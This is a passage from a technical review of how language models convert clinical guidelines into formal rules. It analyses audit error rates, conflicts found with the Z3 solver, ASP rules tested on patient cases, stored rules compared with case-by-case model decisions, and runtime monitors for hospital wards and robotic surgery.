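Using a single auditor is a weakness, because some of these judgements are close. In *Extracting Clinical Guideline Information Using Two Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked five pharmacists to give each of 385 recommendations about drugs and genes one of five labels for the action it recommended. The pharmacists' labels were 97.2% consistent before they met to settle their differences. Judging a whole rule is harder than choosing one of five labels, so a second auditor would probably have disagreed with Xie and Du's auditor on more than a few of the 565 rules.

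The audit covered only one drug class, which also affects the error rates, especially for contextual loss. Doctors prescribe SGLT2 inhibitors for several diseases, so the heading often determines which patients a sentence is about. In a guideline on one disease, every patient has that disease, so a rule that omits it does little harm as long as the program runs the rule only on those patients. The similar names of the gliflozins may also have made wrong entities more common than they would be in other drug classes.

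### How conditions go missing

Guideline authors leave conditions out because their readers can supply them. In *Computer-Interpretable Quality Indicators for Intensive Care Medicine*, von Dincklage, Bublitz and colleagues (2025), who formalised ten German quality indicators by hand, note that intensive care specialists write the indicators for other specialists and often omit what is obvious to them. One indicator is titled "patient-adapted ventilation (for severe lung failure)", and the team included severe lung failure in the conditions of all four rules it derived about ventilator settings. Without that condition, the rules would apply to every patient on a ventilator.

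*Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that omissions were also the most common error when three clinicians reviewed rules that a Claude model had written from British cancer guidelines, so the problem isn't limited to DeepSeek or to diabetes drugs.

Xie and Du's figure of 63 may be too low, because the audit covered only the rules that the system generated and didn't measure how much of the guidelines' advice was missing from them. Their extractor keeps only recommendations that explicitly name a group of patients. If the patient group for "start with a low dose" appears only in the heading, the extractor would presumably discard the sentence, and the auditor would never see a rule for it.

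One remedy is to attach the context to every passage before a model translates it. In *Guideline2Graph* (Kilic, Gurbuz and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a short description of the intended patients and the clinical focus from the first pages of a guideline. The program adds this description and a running summary to each later portion of the text. On one prostate guideline, the system found 87.5% of the links in an expert-checked decision graph, and 69.0% of the links it drew were right. For existing methods, the figures were 16.1% and 19.6%. The study compared whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of the gain is due to the description of the patients.

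Newer systems also try to preserve headings. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the coding assistants are GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and the conversion keeps section headings and leaves eligibility notes attached to the treatments they qualify. The team reviewed and corrected the generated code but did not report how many errors it found, so the results don't show whether the 2026 models would do better than 80.1%.

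*PathWISE* (Abioye, Khan and colleagues, 2026) addresses wrong entities by restricting the model to an approved dictionary of clinical codes. If the dictionary lacks a concept, the model has to insert a marker so that a person can find the code. The paper reports no invented codes for concepts in the dictionary. This restriction wouldn't prevent the liver error in the table, because empagliflozin has its own valid code. Someone has to compare the rule with its source to catch that error.

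An expert who has just read the section on diabetes may fill in the missing condition without noticing that the rule lacks it. von Dincklage and colleagues guarded against this by giving the finished code to a data specialist who had not seen the original indicators. The specialist translated the code back into plain sentences, which should also lack any condition missing from the code. Nine clinicians, including the indicators' main authors, then compared those sentences with what they had meant.

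### From one rule to a set of rules

A hospital would install a whole set of rules, and one wrong rule may be enough to harm a patient. If each rule is right with probability p and errors are independent of each other, the probability that all n rules are right is pⁿ. At Xie and Du's rate this gives

0.801¹⁰ ≈ 0.11 and 0.801²⁰ ≈ 0.01

so a set of ten rules would be free of errors about 11% of the time and a set of twenty about 1% of the time. For a 95% chance that all twenty are right, each rule would have to be right with a probability of about 99.7%.

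Preventing contextual loss would help a great deal. If the 63 rules with this error had been correct, 48 errors would remain and the pass rate would rise to 91.5%. At that rate, a set of ten rules would be entirely correct about 41% of the time, and a set of twenty about 17%.

The errors are probably not independent, though. Rules from the same section share a heading, so a model that misses the heading for one rule is likely to miss it for the neighbouring rules too. Rules about the same drug share a code, and a wrong match can spread to all of them. In the extreme case, where a set is either entirely right or entirely wrong, ten rules would all be right 80% of the time. A set of ten has two wrong rules on average whether or not errors cluster, but clustering produces more sets with no errors and more with many.

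Results from other tasks suggest that errors do cluster. Hsu and colleagues had two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, sort the same 385 recommendations as the pharmacists. The options were to do nothing, consider changing the dose, change the drug, monitor for side effects, or "other". GPT-4o was wrong on 25 recommendations and Gemini on 28. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about two of the same recommendations (25 × 28 / 385). The published counts imply that both were wrong on eight. Some recommendations are evidently harder, such as those that depend on how fast a patient's body breaks down the drug.

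Identical guideline text can produce the same error for different drugs. Hsu and colleagues print the same text for two related antidepressants, trimipramine and imipramine, and in both cases the same wrong answer (change the dose instead of the drug) passed one of their two checks.

Errors also concentrate in weak or complicated advice. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, GPT-4o-mini gave 158 wrong answers about American Heart Association recommendations, and 115 of them concerned a single class of weak recommendations. The review *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* cites an evaluation in which language models were 77% accurate overall but only 29–40% accurate on complex items. Neither result is about writing formal rules, but both make it less plausible that all rules are equally likely to be right. A hospital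 that finds one wrong rule should reread the other rules from the same section before sampling rules elsewhere.

Hsu and colleagues' work also suggests that errors can be found cheaply by using two models and having a person review the cases where they disagree. The two models agreed on 341 of the 385 recommendations, and only one of those shared answers was wrong. Running both models 20 times on every recommendation cost 76 cents. However, their task covers only the action half of a rule, and choosing from five labels is much easier than writing conditions. The method would probably do little against contextual loss, because if both models receive a sentence without its heading, both will omit the diabetes condition and agree.

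### Conflicts between guidelines

After correcting the errors by hand, Xie and Du used Z3 to look for conflicts. For each pair of rules, the solver checks whether each rule's conditions imply the other's, as in an equivalence test, and whether any patient could meet both sets of conditions. This shows whether the rules cover the same patients, one covers a subgroup of the other's patients, or the two groups only partly overlap. Two rules conflict if some patient could meet both sets of conditions and one rule allows a drug that the other prohibits. Xie and Du count milder disagreements, such as "avoid" against "contraindicate", in the same categories when the patient groups are identical or one contains the other.

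| Type of conflict | Patients covered by the two rules | Pairs found | Pairs in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | The same | 37 | 37 |
| Implication | One group contains the other | 115 | 40 |
| Local | The groups overlap | 2,442 | 20 |

An intrinsic conflict is a contradiction. For example, one rule is to continue SGLT2 inhibitors in patients who are on dialysis or have an eGFR below 15, and another is to stop them in the same patients. One implication conflict concerns metformin, another diabetes drug. One rule is to avoid it below an eGFR of 45, and a second contraindicates it below 30. A doctor can follow both by not prescribing metformin below 30, so the rules differ only in strength.

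Local conflicts arise in patients with more than one condition. For example, one rule recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor for diabetes with kidney disease, and another contraindicates it for patients with symptoms of low blood pressure, so the two rules conflict for a patient with both. Xie and Du say that 90.6% of the conflicts are local, but their counts give 94.1% (2,442 of 2,594). They conclude that single-disease guidelines are structurally inadequate for patients with several conditions.

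The number of local conflicts is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Most guidelines recommend a drug for some patients and list reasons not to give it, and a doctor normally reads a contraindication as an exception to the recommendation. In this notation, each exception becomes a conflict with every recommendation that covers some of the same patients. Fifty rules that recommend a drug and fifty that forbid it could produce 2,500 local conflicts even if doctors always knew what to do. Some conflicts are real dilemmas, but Z3 can't distinguish them from ordinary exceptions. The low blood pressure example may be a real dilemma, since the drug protects the kidneys over years while the low blood pressure is a danger now.

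The solver also uses only the medical facts it is given. It treats HAS(t1dm) and HAS(t2dm) as unrelated, so without an extra rule it allows a hypothetical patient with both type 1 and type 2 diabetes and may report a conflict that would hardly ever arise. It can miss relations between rules for the same reason. Xie and Du present a rule for diabetes with kidney disease as a special case of a rule for diabetes with high cardiovascular risk. This makes medical sense because kidney disease raises that risk, but neither condition logically implies the other unless someone adds the connection.

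### The comparison with GPT-5

Xie and Du then tested whether language models could find the relations between rules without a solver. Their test set has 226 pairs of rules, of which 97 conflict, 69 are redundant and 60 have no relation. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of reported conflicts that are real) and recall R (the share of real conflicts that the system reports):

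F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The pipeline scored 0.861 on conflicts without any human correction of its rules, with a precision of 0.826 and a recall of 0.898. GPT-5 scored 0.298, the best result among four models working alone. Its precision was 0.75, but it found only 18 of the 97 conflicts, a recall of 0.186. The gap was much smaller on redundant pairs, where the pipeline scored 0.729, compared with 0.616 for DeepSeek-V3.1 alone and 0.5 for GPT-5 alone. The models working alone also did worse when Xie and Du added up to eight unrelated rules to each test.

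The test set favours the pipeline because Xie and Du built it from the pipeline's own output. Clinical experts corrected wrong rules and labels, but only in the candidate pairs the pipeline supplied. If the extractor dropped a recommendation, the test set contains no conflicts involving it, so missing them doesn't lower the measured recall. The recall of 0.898 therefore applies only to conflicts among those candidate pairs, and recall on the full guidelines could be much lower. A fair test would have clinicians search the guidelines for conflicts before any system had processed them.

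The labels also depend on the solver's definitions, which count a recommendation and its contraindication as a conflict. A narrower definition could reasonably exclude such pairs, and would tend to produce the high precision and low recall seen in GPT-5's results. But this can explain at most part of the low recall, because GPT-5 found only 18 conflicts in total and so missed at least 19 of the 37 pairs in which both rules cover the same patients. Some of those pairs may differ only in strength, but a model that misses many of them is not a good conflict detector even by a narrow definition.

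The test also underrepresents local conflicts, which make up 94% of the conflicts in the guidelines (2,442 pairs) but only 21% of those in the test (20 pairs). An F1 score on this mixture doesn't predict how many false alarms the pipeline would raise on a complete set of guidelines.

The experiment did not have GPT-5 write rules for Z3, so it compares a model that has a solver with models that don't. The results are reasonable evidence that a solver helps with comparing rules, but not that DeepSeek-V3.1 writes better rules than GPT-5. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

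The 0.861 may seem hard to reconcile with the audit. If each rule is right 80.1% of the time and errors are independent, both rules in a pair are right only 64% of the time, yet the pipeline found about 90% of the conflicts. The likely reason is that many errors in a rule leave the conflict in place. Take two invented rules:

HAS(t2dm) ∧ VALUE(egfr) < 45 → CONTRAINDICATE(SGLT2i)

HAS(heart_failure) ∧ VALUE(egfr) < 45 → RECOMMEND(SGLT2i)

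The rules have a local conflict, which affects patients with both diseases. If the diabetes condition is left out, the prohibition covers everyone with an eGFR below 45, and the conflict becomes an implication conflict. The pipeline reports a conflict in both cases and gets credit for it in the overall score. A hospital that used the faulty prohibition would withhold the drug from heart failure patients with an eGFR below 45 who don't have diabetes.

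## Generated guideline rules run as programs

An auditor who reads rules one at a time can tell whether each rule matches its source text, but not what the whole set recommends for a particular patient. That requires running the rules as a program on test patients. Gupta and colleagues did this with rules that a language model wrote from cancer guidelines by England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). Lu and colleagues compared stored rules with language models that apply a guideline directly, one patient at a time. The rules in both studies concern diagnosis and treatment, and hardly any involve time.

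### What test patients reveal

Gupta and colleagues print these two ASP rules about a specialised CT scan for suspected pancreatic cancer:

```
offer("pancreatic protocol CT") :- have("obstructive jaundice").
offer("pancreatic protocol CT") :- have("pancreatic abnormalities"),
                                   not have("jaundice").
```

Each rule looks reasonable, but together they miss patients who have pancreatic abnormalities and non-obstructive jaundice, such as jaundice from hepatitis. The first rule requires obstructive jaundice (from a blocked bile duct) and the second requires no jaundice, so neither recommends the scan. A tester who ran the rules on such a patient would notice the empty output, and a clinician could then decide whether these patients need their own rule.

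Another test patient has pancreatic abnormalities and a record that lists "obstructive jaundice" but not "jaundice". The program doesn't connect the two terms, so it treats this patient as having no jaundice, and both rules apply. This error does no harm here because both rules recommend the same scan, but it would matter for later rules meant only for people without jaundice.

Running the rules can also expose contradictions. Gupta and colleagues prompt the model to write "do not" recommendations as constraints, which are headless ASP rules that forbid a combination of statements. One constraint forbids endoscopic ultrasound, in which a doctor passes an ultrasound probe down the throat, for people with hereditary pancreatitis. If another rule recommends this test for such a patient, the program has no solution, and the patient gets no recommendations, even about unrelated matters. The constraint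 is also stricter than its source, since NICE states that its recommendations are not mandatory and that professionals remain responsible for decisions about individual patients.

A third kind of fault is an unreachable rule, which no patient can trigger. One worked example in the prompt lists a finding as "unclear diagnosis", but the rule in that example requires "diagnosis unclear". A solver treats these as two different findings, so a record with the first wording would never trigger the rule. A log of which rules fired over many test patients would show that this one never did, but the reason might be that the test patients included no one the rule covers. To distinguish the two cases, a solver can search for any possible patient who meets the rule's conditions, as in a vacuity check, as long as it has a list of the terms that the records use.

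### From a guideline sentence to a program

Gupta and colleagues used the sections on diagnosis and staging from three NICE guidelines, on pancreatic cancer, lung cancer and the referral of people with suspected cancer. They organised these into a pancreatic and a lung data set. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model they tested. It converts the text in three steps, with six worked examples in the prompt for each:

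1. It lists the medical terms in the text by category, such as symptoms, imaging and treatments.
2. It defines forms of statement that connect the terms, such as *have(symptom)* and *offer(imaging)*.
3. It writes ASP rules from these terms and statements.

One recommendation is to consider an urgent CT scan for people aged 60 and over who have weight loss and at least one of seven other symptoms. The first step yields "CT", "60", "urgent" and the eight symptoms, and the second yields the forms *consider(imaging, finding)* and *have(symptom)*. The finished rule, with the list of the seven other symptoms abbreviated in square brackets, is

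```
consider("CT", "urgent") :-
    age(X), X >= 60, have("weight loss"),
    1 { [one statement for each of the seven other symptoms] } 7.
```

The part in braces holds if the patient has at least one and at most seven of the listed symptoms.

The prompt contains a longer version of the same recommendation, which calls for the scan within two weeks, or an ultrasound if CT is not available. The generated rule has no deadline, so a program could not use it to detect a late scan. The wording that Gupta and colleagues print beside the rule as the original guideline text also omits the deadline. If the reviewers saw only that wording, they could not have noticed that the deadline was missing from the rule.

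### Tests that share the author's mistake

This recommendation is also one of the prompt's six worked examples, and the rule given there has an error. It requires X > 60, which excludes people who are exactly 60, and the explanation beside it also says "over the age of 60". Claude still wrote X >= 60, perhaps because the prompt's general instructions use that form for ages.

A test patient aged exactly 60 would expose the error, but only if the tester expects the right answer. Whoever wrote the example seems to have misread the guideline, since the rule and its explanation contain the same mistake. If that person had also written the test, they would have expected no scan at 60, and the wrong rule would have passed.

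The rule is small enough to test exhaustively. With three ages (59, 60 and 61), weight loss present or absent, and every combination of the seven other symptoms, there are

3 × 2 × 2⁷ = 768

possible patients. The correct rule recommends a scan for 254 of them and the faulty one for 127. A program can find every patient on whom the two versions disagree almost instantly, but someone still has to go back to the guideline to decide which version is right.

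Automatic tests have the same weakness if they come from the system that wrote the rules. The pipeline in *MedGuideX* (2026) converts each recommendation into a decision tree and the tree into a Python function, then checks that the function runs on sampled inputs and is consistent with the tree. These checks can catch mistakes in converting the tree to code, but if the tree lacks a condition, the function will lack it too and still pass. In an early attempt in 2023, Kang, Van Woensel and Seneviratne asked models to turn insurance texts into decision logic, smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) and tests for those contracts. They found that even code that ran could give wrong results (*Using Large Language Models for Generating Smart Contracts for Health Insurance*, 2024).

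Tests are more independent if the person writing them works from the guideline and has not seen the rules. Gupta and colleagues came close to this, because oncologists wrote the test patient cases and clinicians validated the expected recommendations.

### What three clinicians found

Before running the rules on patients, Gupta and colleagues had three clinicians review them independently. The clinicians received an introduction to ASP and then saw each guideline statement beside the generated rule and a version of the rule in restricted English. They put each translation into one of five categories:

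- correct
- incorrect, medically or logically
- missing key information, but still clinically effective
- containing content that the guideline does not
- no translation at all

The reviewers agreed fairly well. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.716 for the three-step method on both data sets. If the reviewers would agree on half of the items by chance, a kappa of 0.716 means they agreed on about 86%.

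The three-step method produced 40 rules from the pancreatic text and 56 from the lung text. Most of the pancreatic translations were correct. On the lung text, accuracy averaged 54.8% across the three reviewers. A single prompt with the same examples but no intermediate steps averaged 58.2%, though it left more statements untranslated. Without worked examples, the model didn't produce valid ASP.

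A significance test found no reliable difference between 54.8% and 58.2%. However, the test used the spread among three people who rated the same rules, so it does not measure how much the rules would change if the model wrote them again.

The lung result is the fairer measure of how the method would do on a new guideline, because all the worked examples came from the pancreatic text. For some pancreatic recommendations, including the one about the CT scan, the prompt already contained a rule. The 54.8% can't be compared directly with the 80.1% in Xie and Du's audit of drug rules, because Gupta and colleagues' categories include statements that the model failed to translate, while Xie and Du's auditor saw only finished rules. The reviewers considered some of the lung rules usable even though they were not fully correct, since the category for missing information includes only rules that remain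 clinically effective.

Omissions were the most common error, as in Xie and Du's audit, and most were of details. The model wrote *need("surveillance")* without naming pancreatic cancer as the disease to look for, and it dropped words such as "urgent". The worked examples in the prompt may have encouraged this. The guideline advises against endoscopic ultrasound *to detect pancreatic cancer* in people with hereditary pancreatitis, but the prompt's constraint omits the purpose and so forbids the test whatever it is for. The prompt's rule for the CT scan omits the two-week timeframe.

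The model rarely invented content. In the only pancreatic case, it wrote "pancreatic protocol CT" where the guideline has "CT", probably because the longer term occurs often nearby. Most of the untranslated statements were about organisations rather than patients, so they didn't fit the "if the patient has this, offer that" form of the other rules. An example is that every cancer alliance should have rapid access to a certain kind of scan.

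The most important error for surgical and other procedural rules concerns order. One recommendation is to offer the CT scan before draining the bile duct, and the model consistently failed to represent the drainage as a separate action. This rule has the same form as the gallbladder rule, and with *ct* and *drain* as momentary events it would be

(¬drain) W ct

The second step had produced a statement form for draining a structure, so the model had a way to express that action. But the framework has no time stamps. The prompt handles sequence with the rule *offered(X) :- offer(X)*, which counts a test as already offered as soon as the program recommends it. This rule can link a follow-up test to an earlier one, but it can't check whether staff did two things in the right order. The example covers only one recommendation, but it is some of the most direct evidence on how a recent model handles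 order in a real clinical guideline.

Gupta and colleagues propose worked examples with more detailed statements and better categories of terms, which should reduce omissions. They also conclude that experts must review and refine the rules before the rules can be used safely.

### Running the rules on 20 patients

The oncologists wrote 20 short descriptions of patients with pancreatic cancer, based on real cases. Claude turned each description into facts, and the ASP solver Clingo combined these with the generated rules. The program reached a precision of 0.894, a recall of 0.766 and an F1 score of 0.825.

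The published results for each patient add up to 59 correct rule firings, 7 extra and 18 missed. Rule 1.1.18 was supposed to fire for all 20 patients and did. Without it, recall falls to 39 out of 57, or 68%, so the program missed nearly a third of the recommendations that depended on the individual patient.

Two rules account for 11 of the 25 mistakes. Rule 1.1.5 applied to seven patients but fired for none of them. A rule labelled 1.2.5_B fired wrongly for four patients, the same four to whom rule 1.2.5 applied. If both had worked, recall would have been 86% and precision 96%. Gupta and colleagues attribute most mistakes to missing or superfluous patient facts, not to the rules. But when a rule fails for every patient it covers, the cause is probably systematic, such as a fact that the model never extracts or a condition that no patient's description meets. One repair might then fix all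 seven failures of rule 1.1.5.

At least one mistake may be a scoring error. For one patient, the reference lists rule "1.10" and the program outputs "1.1.10". These are probably the same recommendation, but the scoring counts them as one missed rule and one extra rule.

The scores also miss some errors. They record only which rule numbers fired, so a rule that recommends "surveillance" for the right patients without naming the disease would still count as correct. Claude extracted only facts that matched conditions in the rules, so nothing prompts the model to look in the patient's description for a condition that a rule wrongly omits. The 20 patients triggered only about 64% of the rules, so more than a third could contain any error without affecting the score.

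### Stored rules against models that decide for themselves

A hospital could give a model the guideline and ask it what to do for each patient, instead of using the model to write rules. Lu and colleagues compared this approach with MedDEx, a system that runs stored rules. Three small open models with seven or eight billion parameters made the case-by-case decisions and also supplied MedDEx with patient facts. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the stored rules. The team corrected them, partly by testing them on examples from the guidelines, and froze them before the evaluation. No independent clinicians validated the rules.

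There were three sets of test cases:

- MedGUIDE has 7,747 multiple-choice questions based on 53 decision trees.
- MEGA-CDP has 7,458 patient cases based on 440 decision trees, and scores both the conclusion and the path to it.
- LungCURE has 1,000 real lung cancer records in Chinese and English, with the treatment plan that the patient's doctor wrote.

The clearest comparison uses LungCURE. The system must assign each patient to one of nine treatment scenarios, such as "operable" or "metastatic, with a mutation that a drug can target, first treatment". The rules and the language model received the same structured facts about each patient and the correct cancer stage, so any difference is due to how they applied the guideline. The table gives the percentage of patients whose assigned scenario exactly matched the doctor's plan.

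| Who chooses the scenario | All patients | Not metastatic | Metastatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of scenarios | 38.3 | 69.4 | 4.9 |
| … and the guideline's entry conditions | 59.5 | 69.2 | 49.1 |
| … and step-by-step reasoning | 58.3 | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| … and nine worked examples | 35.4 | 58.2 | 11.0 |
| … and five answers per patient | 36.1 | 58.2 | 12.5 |
| Model held to a fixed answer format, without reasoning | 12.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
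| Stored rules | 79.9 | 73.5 | 86.8 |

Giving the model the guideline's entry conditions improved its answers a great deal. Step-by-step reasoning improved them slightly for patients with metastatic disease but made them worse for other patients. Worked examples made the answers considerably worse, even though the examples showed the same decisions as the stored rules. Sampling five answers per patient barely helped.

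Nearly all of the rules' advantage comes from metastatic patients. For the other patients, the rules are only about four points better than the best prompt. For metastatic patients, the rules check first for a targetable mutation, then for progression after earlier treatment, then for a small number of metastases, and the first condition that fits determines the scenario. A program follows this order exactly, but a small model can easily stop at the wrong condition.

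On MEGA-CDP, extra reasoning also lowered accuracy in some systems. A single call to Qwen3-8B reached the right conclusion in 83.2% of cases. Three systems that prompt the model to act as several specialists, or to plan and then criticise its own work, scored between 72.7% and 78.6%. One of these, MedAgents, needed about 20 model calls and 211 seconds per case. MedDEx scored 96.3% with 2.3 calls and 15 seconds per case.

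The 96.3% score is less impressive than it looks because the coding assistants compiled the rules from the same decision trees that define the right answers. Any medical error in a tree would appear in both the rules and the answers. Given correct patient facts, the rules should score close to 100%, so most of the remaining mistakes probably come from extracting those facts from the record. On MedGUIDE, where several options can remain after the rules have run, MedDEx scored less than half a point higher than the best alternative method.

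LungCURE is a more independent test because its answers come from doctors. But a fixed program derived each scenario from keywords in the doctor's plan, and doctors can have good reasons to depart from a guideline. The other 20.1% therefore includes justified departures, keyword mistakes, wrong patient facts and errors in the rules, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

The comparison is also uneven. Two of the strongest models available in autumn 2026 drafted the rules, while models with at most eight billion parameters decided each case. The results are good evidence that a small model does better with stored rules than alone. GPT-6 Astra helped write the rules, and the results don't show that it would be less reliable than those rules if it applied the guideline directly.

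### What the rules need from the model

How well stored rules work depends on the patient facts they receive. With Qwen2.5-7B on the English records, the scenario matched the doctor's plan for 67.0% of patients when MedDEx had to work out the cancer stage from the record. When the same rules received a free-text summary and a stage predicted by the model, the match rate fell to 24.7%.

Lu and colleagues therefore divide the work between the language model and a set of rules. The model reads the record and fills in a fixed list of facts, such as tumour size, affected lymph nodes and earlier treatment. The rules then calculate the stage and choose the scenario. The model writes the treatment plan using only the guideline text for that scenario. Lu and colleagues recommend this division whenever a decision procedure is already written down and people can name and check the facts it depends on.

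Calculating the stage by rule instead of asking the model raised the share of exactly correct stages from 8.1% to 26.9%. That is still low, but many staging mistakes don't change the scenario. The choice of scenario also affects the final plan less than the table suggests. When Lu and colleagues let the model rather than the rules choose the scenario, agreement between the final plan and the doctor's fell by only 4.7 points, possibly because neighbouring scenarios often lead to similar drugs.

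Missing facts are a risk for these rules, as they are in ASP. The last entry for metastatic patients covers those who fit none of the earlier ones, and it leads to treatment for cancers without a targetable mutation. A patient with no recorded mutation test could be assigned to this entry by default, when the right step would be to order the test. The model can mark the mutation status as unknown, but Lu and colleagues did not evaluate a version that stops and asks for the missing result. Gupta and colleagues warn of the same problem and want clinicians to make sure that a program distinguishes "absent" from "unknown".

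### One wrong rule or many separate decisions

The two studies answer different questions:

| | Gupta and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rules drafted by | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Human correction before the test | none | the researchers revised the rules |
| Rules judged by | three clinicians | the researchers |
| Test on patients | 20 written cases, F1 of 0.825 | 1,000 lung cancer records, 79.9% agreement with given stages |
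| Comparison with a model deciding alone | no | yes, with small models |

Gupta and colleagues measured how good unedited rules are but did not test whether a model would do better without them. Lu and colleagues tested this with rules that people had already corrected. A hospital that wanted similar results would have to correct its rules first.

A wrong stored rule fails in the same way for every patient it covers. Suppose a rule applies to 200 patients a year and has a 10% chance of being wrong, while a model deciding case by case has a 10% chance of being wrong for each patient. Both average 20 wrong decisions a year, but the stored rule has a 90% chance of producing none and a 10% chance of producing 200. If the model's errors are independent, it will make roughly 12 to 28 in most years, and practically never zero.

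A stored rule is therefore riskier if nobody checks it, but it's also much easier to check. A reviewer can read one rule and correct it once for all 200 patients. If the model decides each case itself, the reviewer has to examine 200 decisions to find its errors, and correcting one doesn't prevent the next. Stored rules also make mistakes easier to trace. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a patient whose tumour had been removed had cancer in one lymph node. Another system missed the node, and this error was visible in the stage it recorded, so the researchers could tell that the system had misread the patient's record and that the guideline wasn't at fault.

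The independence assumption favors the model, however. With worked examples in its prompt, the small model chose the right scenario for only 11% of metastatic patients, so it failed most of that group, much as a wrong rule would. A hospital would then face the same repeated error as with a wrong stored rule, but would have no rule that anyone could read and correct.

Neither study measured how often a model changes its decision when given the same patient's details twice. Lu and colleagues set their models to pick the most probable next word every time, which removes most of this variation. But a model could still respond differently when two doctors describe the same patient in different words. Stored rules only partly solve this, because a model still extracts the facts from the doctor's text.

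A hospital could also use case-by-case decisions to look for wrong rules. If a strong model disagrees with the same stored rule for many patients, someone should check that rule against the guideline. In Gupta and colleagues' test, a model that had read the guideline directly might have flagged rule 1.1.5 this way, without anyone writing the expected answers first.

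## Proposals for monitoring care against formal rules

A runtime monitor is a program that checks events against a specification while staff are giving care. Research teams have proposed such monitors for hospital wards, robot-assisted operations and patients who have heart or lung surgery. Because these proposals are designs rather than trials, they can show that a logic can express certain rules, that a computer could check them fast enough, and at which points a person has to agree, but not how many alerts would be right or whether patients would do better. None of the designs has a language model write the rules, so they can't be used to estimate how often a model gets a formula wrong, though they can help work out what a wrong formula would do on a ward.

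### A robot that checks a care plan

*Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* (Franchini, Mallardi and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing clinical pathways in STL, the temporal logic for measured quantities, and having a robot check them. A clinical pathway is a plan of a patient's care over time, with the times for drugs and measurements and the range in which results should fall. When a step is due, the robot drives to the patient, confirms with its camera that the patient is there, and starts the measurement on a wearable device.

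The pathways contain four kinds of constraint:

- Range constraints keep a quantity within limits, such as a systolic blood pressure between 110 and 140 mmHg.
- Temporal constraints set when and how often measurements take place.
- Sequence constraints set the order of clinical actions.
- Cross-modal constraints link events on different devices. After the pill dispenser opens, for example, the blood-pressure cuff should register a fall within a certain time.

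The full specification joins all of these with "and". A separate counter handles requirements such as five measurements in 24 hours, which standard STL doesn't cover. When a formula fails, the monitor reports its robustness value, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the part of the specification that failed. It also classifies the failure as a patient problem, an equipment fault, or tampering.

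The translation from pathway to STL happens offline, on a separate system, and the robot receives the finished formulas at the start of a session. It can evaluate the formulas but cannot write or change them, because a software fault or an attacker might otherwise silence an alert by raising a limit. This restriction also prevents the robot from correcting a translation error, which stays in place until a person finds it.

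It isn't settled how a clinician's written pathway would be translated into formal rules. Franchini and colleagues want rule-writing to stay under clinical governance, but they list writing specifications as an open limitation because it requires either a library of templates or a tool that clinicians can use. Someone also has to fill the templates with values from guidelines and from data on how fast drugs act. A language model could do this step, but it would be prone to all the errors that the audits found.

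### One wrong number in a blood-pressure rule

The paper's example is a patient with high blood pressure who takes pills at 07:00 and 21:00. For a reading BP, the robustness of the range rule is the distance to the nearer limit:

min(BP − 110, 140 − BP)

At 08:55 the cuff reads 152. The robustness is min(42, −12) = −12, and the monitor raises an alert.

If the translator had written 160 instead of 140, the same reading would give min(42, 8) = +8 and trigger no alert. The monitor would also miss every other reading from 141 to 160. The +8 even looks safer than the +2 that a normal reading of 138 scores under the correct rule. The confidence score wouldn't reveal the error, because it reflects uncertainty about the patient's data and assumes the limits are correct. The wrong formula would also pass the basic automatic checks.

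Leaving out a limit can be worse. Without the lower limit, a blood pressure reading of 95 scores 140 − 95 = +45 instead of −15. This patient takes two pills a day to lower blood pressure, so missing a low reading could be dangerous.

The pathway also expects the blood pressure to respond one to three hours after each pill. With time in hours, the rule is

G(pill → F[1,3] drop)

where *drop* means that the pressure has fallen by some agreed amount. After the 07:00 pill, the monitor looks for a drop between 08:00 and 10:00. If the program reads the numbers as minutes, it looks between 07:01 and 07:03, before the drug can have worked, and reports a violation after practically every pill. In this design the monitor can lock the dispenser when a pill seems to have had no effect, so the error might even keep the patient from the next dose.

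The opposite mistake is to convert the window to 60 and 180 minutes while the program still counts in hours, so that the window runs from two and a half to seven and a half days after the pill. Some later pill will almost certainly have lowered the pressure by then, so the rule would hardly ever report anything. Staff would notice the first unit error within a day, but they might not notice this one, or the limit of 160, for months.

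Even the correct response rule has a gap. In the example, the dispenser opens a second time at 21:02, and Franchini and colleagues treat the lack of a later fall in pressure as one sign of tampering. But the monitor can't confirm that there was no fall until 00:02. The real pill from 21:00 should also lower the pressure in nearly the same window, which would make the extra opening look genuine. Only the limit of two pills a day detects the extra opening promptly.

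The team wants to rank alerts by robustness, which would require a common scale. In the example, the high blood pressure scores −12, the extra pill −8, and a measurement that stopped after nine seconds −21, so the interrupted measurement would rank as the most serious of the three.

### Warnings during robot-assisted surgery

A surgeon who operates through a robot sees a magnified picture but feels no resistance when an instrument touches something. Gogoladze, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Run-time Monitoring for Robot-Assisted Surgery*, want to warn surgeons of danger during the removal of the oesophagus. The team, based mainly in Utrecht, drew up a list of properties with its medical experts and expressed some of them in LTL on finite traces. One is

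G(distance > d)

for the distance between an instrument and the aorta. The hard part is choosing d. A warning at zero distance is correct but too late, and a warning at one centimetre would interrupt surgeons who have good reason to work closer than that. The team thinks a good rule would also depend on the phase of the operation and on the speed and direction of the instrument. A language model is unlikely to find such a limit in a guideline.

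"Hesitant movement" is harder still. The team suggests forbidding a speed that is above some limit, then below it, then above it again in three successive states:

G ¬(fast ∧ X slow ∧ X X fast)

The length of the dip this formula detects depends on how often the system records a state. At 25 states a second, the frame rate of the video in the team's later test, it detects only a dip that lasts a single state, or about 0.04 seconds, so it would miss a surgeon's half-second hesitation.

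Another example formula requires the instrument to move forward at every step until the surgeon has tied the knot. The first state has no earlier position to compare with, so the team suggests setting the earlier position equal to the current one. The instrument then counts as not moving forward in the first state, so the formula rejects every recording that doesn't begin with the knot already tied.

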